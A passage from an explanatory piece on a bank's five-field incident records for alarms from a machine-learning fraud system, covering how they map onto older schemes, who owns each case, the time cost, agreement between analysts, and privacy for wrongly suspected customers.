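Software could translate the five fields into the older schemes. For the European taxonomy, it could label every case "undetermined" until one cause reached high confidence. It could then relabel the false feedback as "unauthorised modification of information". VERIS already has separate fields for the asset and the effect, so much of the record would transfer directly. The bank could continue its old totals, and the record would extend the existing schemes rather than replace them.

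The five fields do not show who should work on the case. The data scientists and the security team both have a reason to look at the alarm on Monday, and each may assume the other is dealing with it. Bieringer and colleagues cite research which found that people in organisations often assume another team is responsible for security. The bank should name one person for each open case and set a date for the next review. Otherwise, a low-confidence cause could remain in the record for months because nobody had returned to it.

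The extra detail takes time. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to open a record and 10 minutes for each of two updates. For 51 alarms, that is about 30 hours a year. Choosing a single label, at three minutes per alarm, would take about two and a half hours. Software could reduce the difference by filling in the symptom and the model version automatically, and many seasonal alarms would need only one update. The bank would also have to change its ticket system, train its staff and maintain the translation into older schemes.

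Analysts have more chances to disagree when there are more fields. If two analysts agreed on each field 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five in about 59% of cases (0.9^5). A count based on one field would be more reliable than a count of complete matches, but the confidence field could be especially inconsistent because one analyst may choose "medium" where another would choose "high". The written definitions would help only if the bank checked how its own staff applied them.

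Early suspicions can also harm innocent people. On Wednesday, the record connects a group of customers with fraud, although they might be relatives who share a computer and misunderstood the bank's question. The bank would need to limit who can see their names and correct the entry if they turn out to be honest. It should still keep the alarm, the dates and the final cause.
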